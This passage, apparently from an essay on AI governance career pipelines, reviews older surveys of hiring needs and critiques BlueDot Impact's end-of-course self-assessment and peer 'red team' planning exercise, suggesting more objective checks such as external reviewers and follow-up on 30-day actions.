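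Older surveys of hiring are now mostly of historical interest. *Some talent needs in AI governance* reports interviews with a small number of people who were hiring at research organisations, think tanks and AI laboratories, and warns that interest in a type of worker didn't mean a vacancy was coming. Hazell (2023), in *AI Governance Talent Profiles We’d Like to See*, described the kinds of people a funder hoped to support. Both are from before the EU's AI Act took effect and states began to require incident reports, so they can't show how many employers now need someone to work on those laws. A new survey could go beyond opinions by having employers mark the same anonymous memos, some by fellowship graduates and some by other applicants, and say whom they would interview.

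### Ending with a self-assessment

Participants in BlueDot Impact's governance course finish by making a plan instead of taking an exam. BlueDot suggests they spend 20 minutes on what they now believe, 15 on what needs doing and 25 on what they should do themselves. They name two or three uncertainties that would change their views if resolved. They then choose three to five pieces of work that need doing, and note whether anyone is already doing each one well and what holds it back, such as money, political will or technical knowledge.

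Next, participants list what they have to offer and what they lack, with prompts on professional expertise, coding, writing, contacts, location, savings and free time. To stop them hedging, BlueDot makes them name the one thing they would work on for the next six months and decide how to spend an imaginary grant of $1 million. They finish with an action for the next 30 days and a six-month plan, which a red team criticises.

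This is a sensible way to plan a career. Participants know better than an examiner whether they can move to Washington or live without a salary for six months, but they are much less reliable judges of whether they write clearly under pressure. The British trial suggests that a course can raise confidence much more than knowledge. After five units with friendly peers, a participant may list "policy writing" as an asset because nobody in the group has had to act on one of their briefs.

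The red team is meant to catch such mistakes, and BlueDot tells it to consider whether the participant is suited to the work, but fellow newcomers can't easily judge that and friends may be too kind. A participant who wants to work in Congress could give the group a real job notice and a page written in an hour, and ask a former staffer whether the page would earn an interview. BlueDot ran a similar test in 2024, when it hired people to judge projects and had applicants judge one first.

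The 30-day action is the easiest part to check. BlueDot could ask each participant on day 31 whether they had sent the application or contacted the person they named, and after six months ask which of their supposed assets had been useful.
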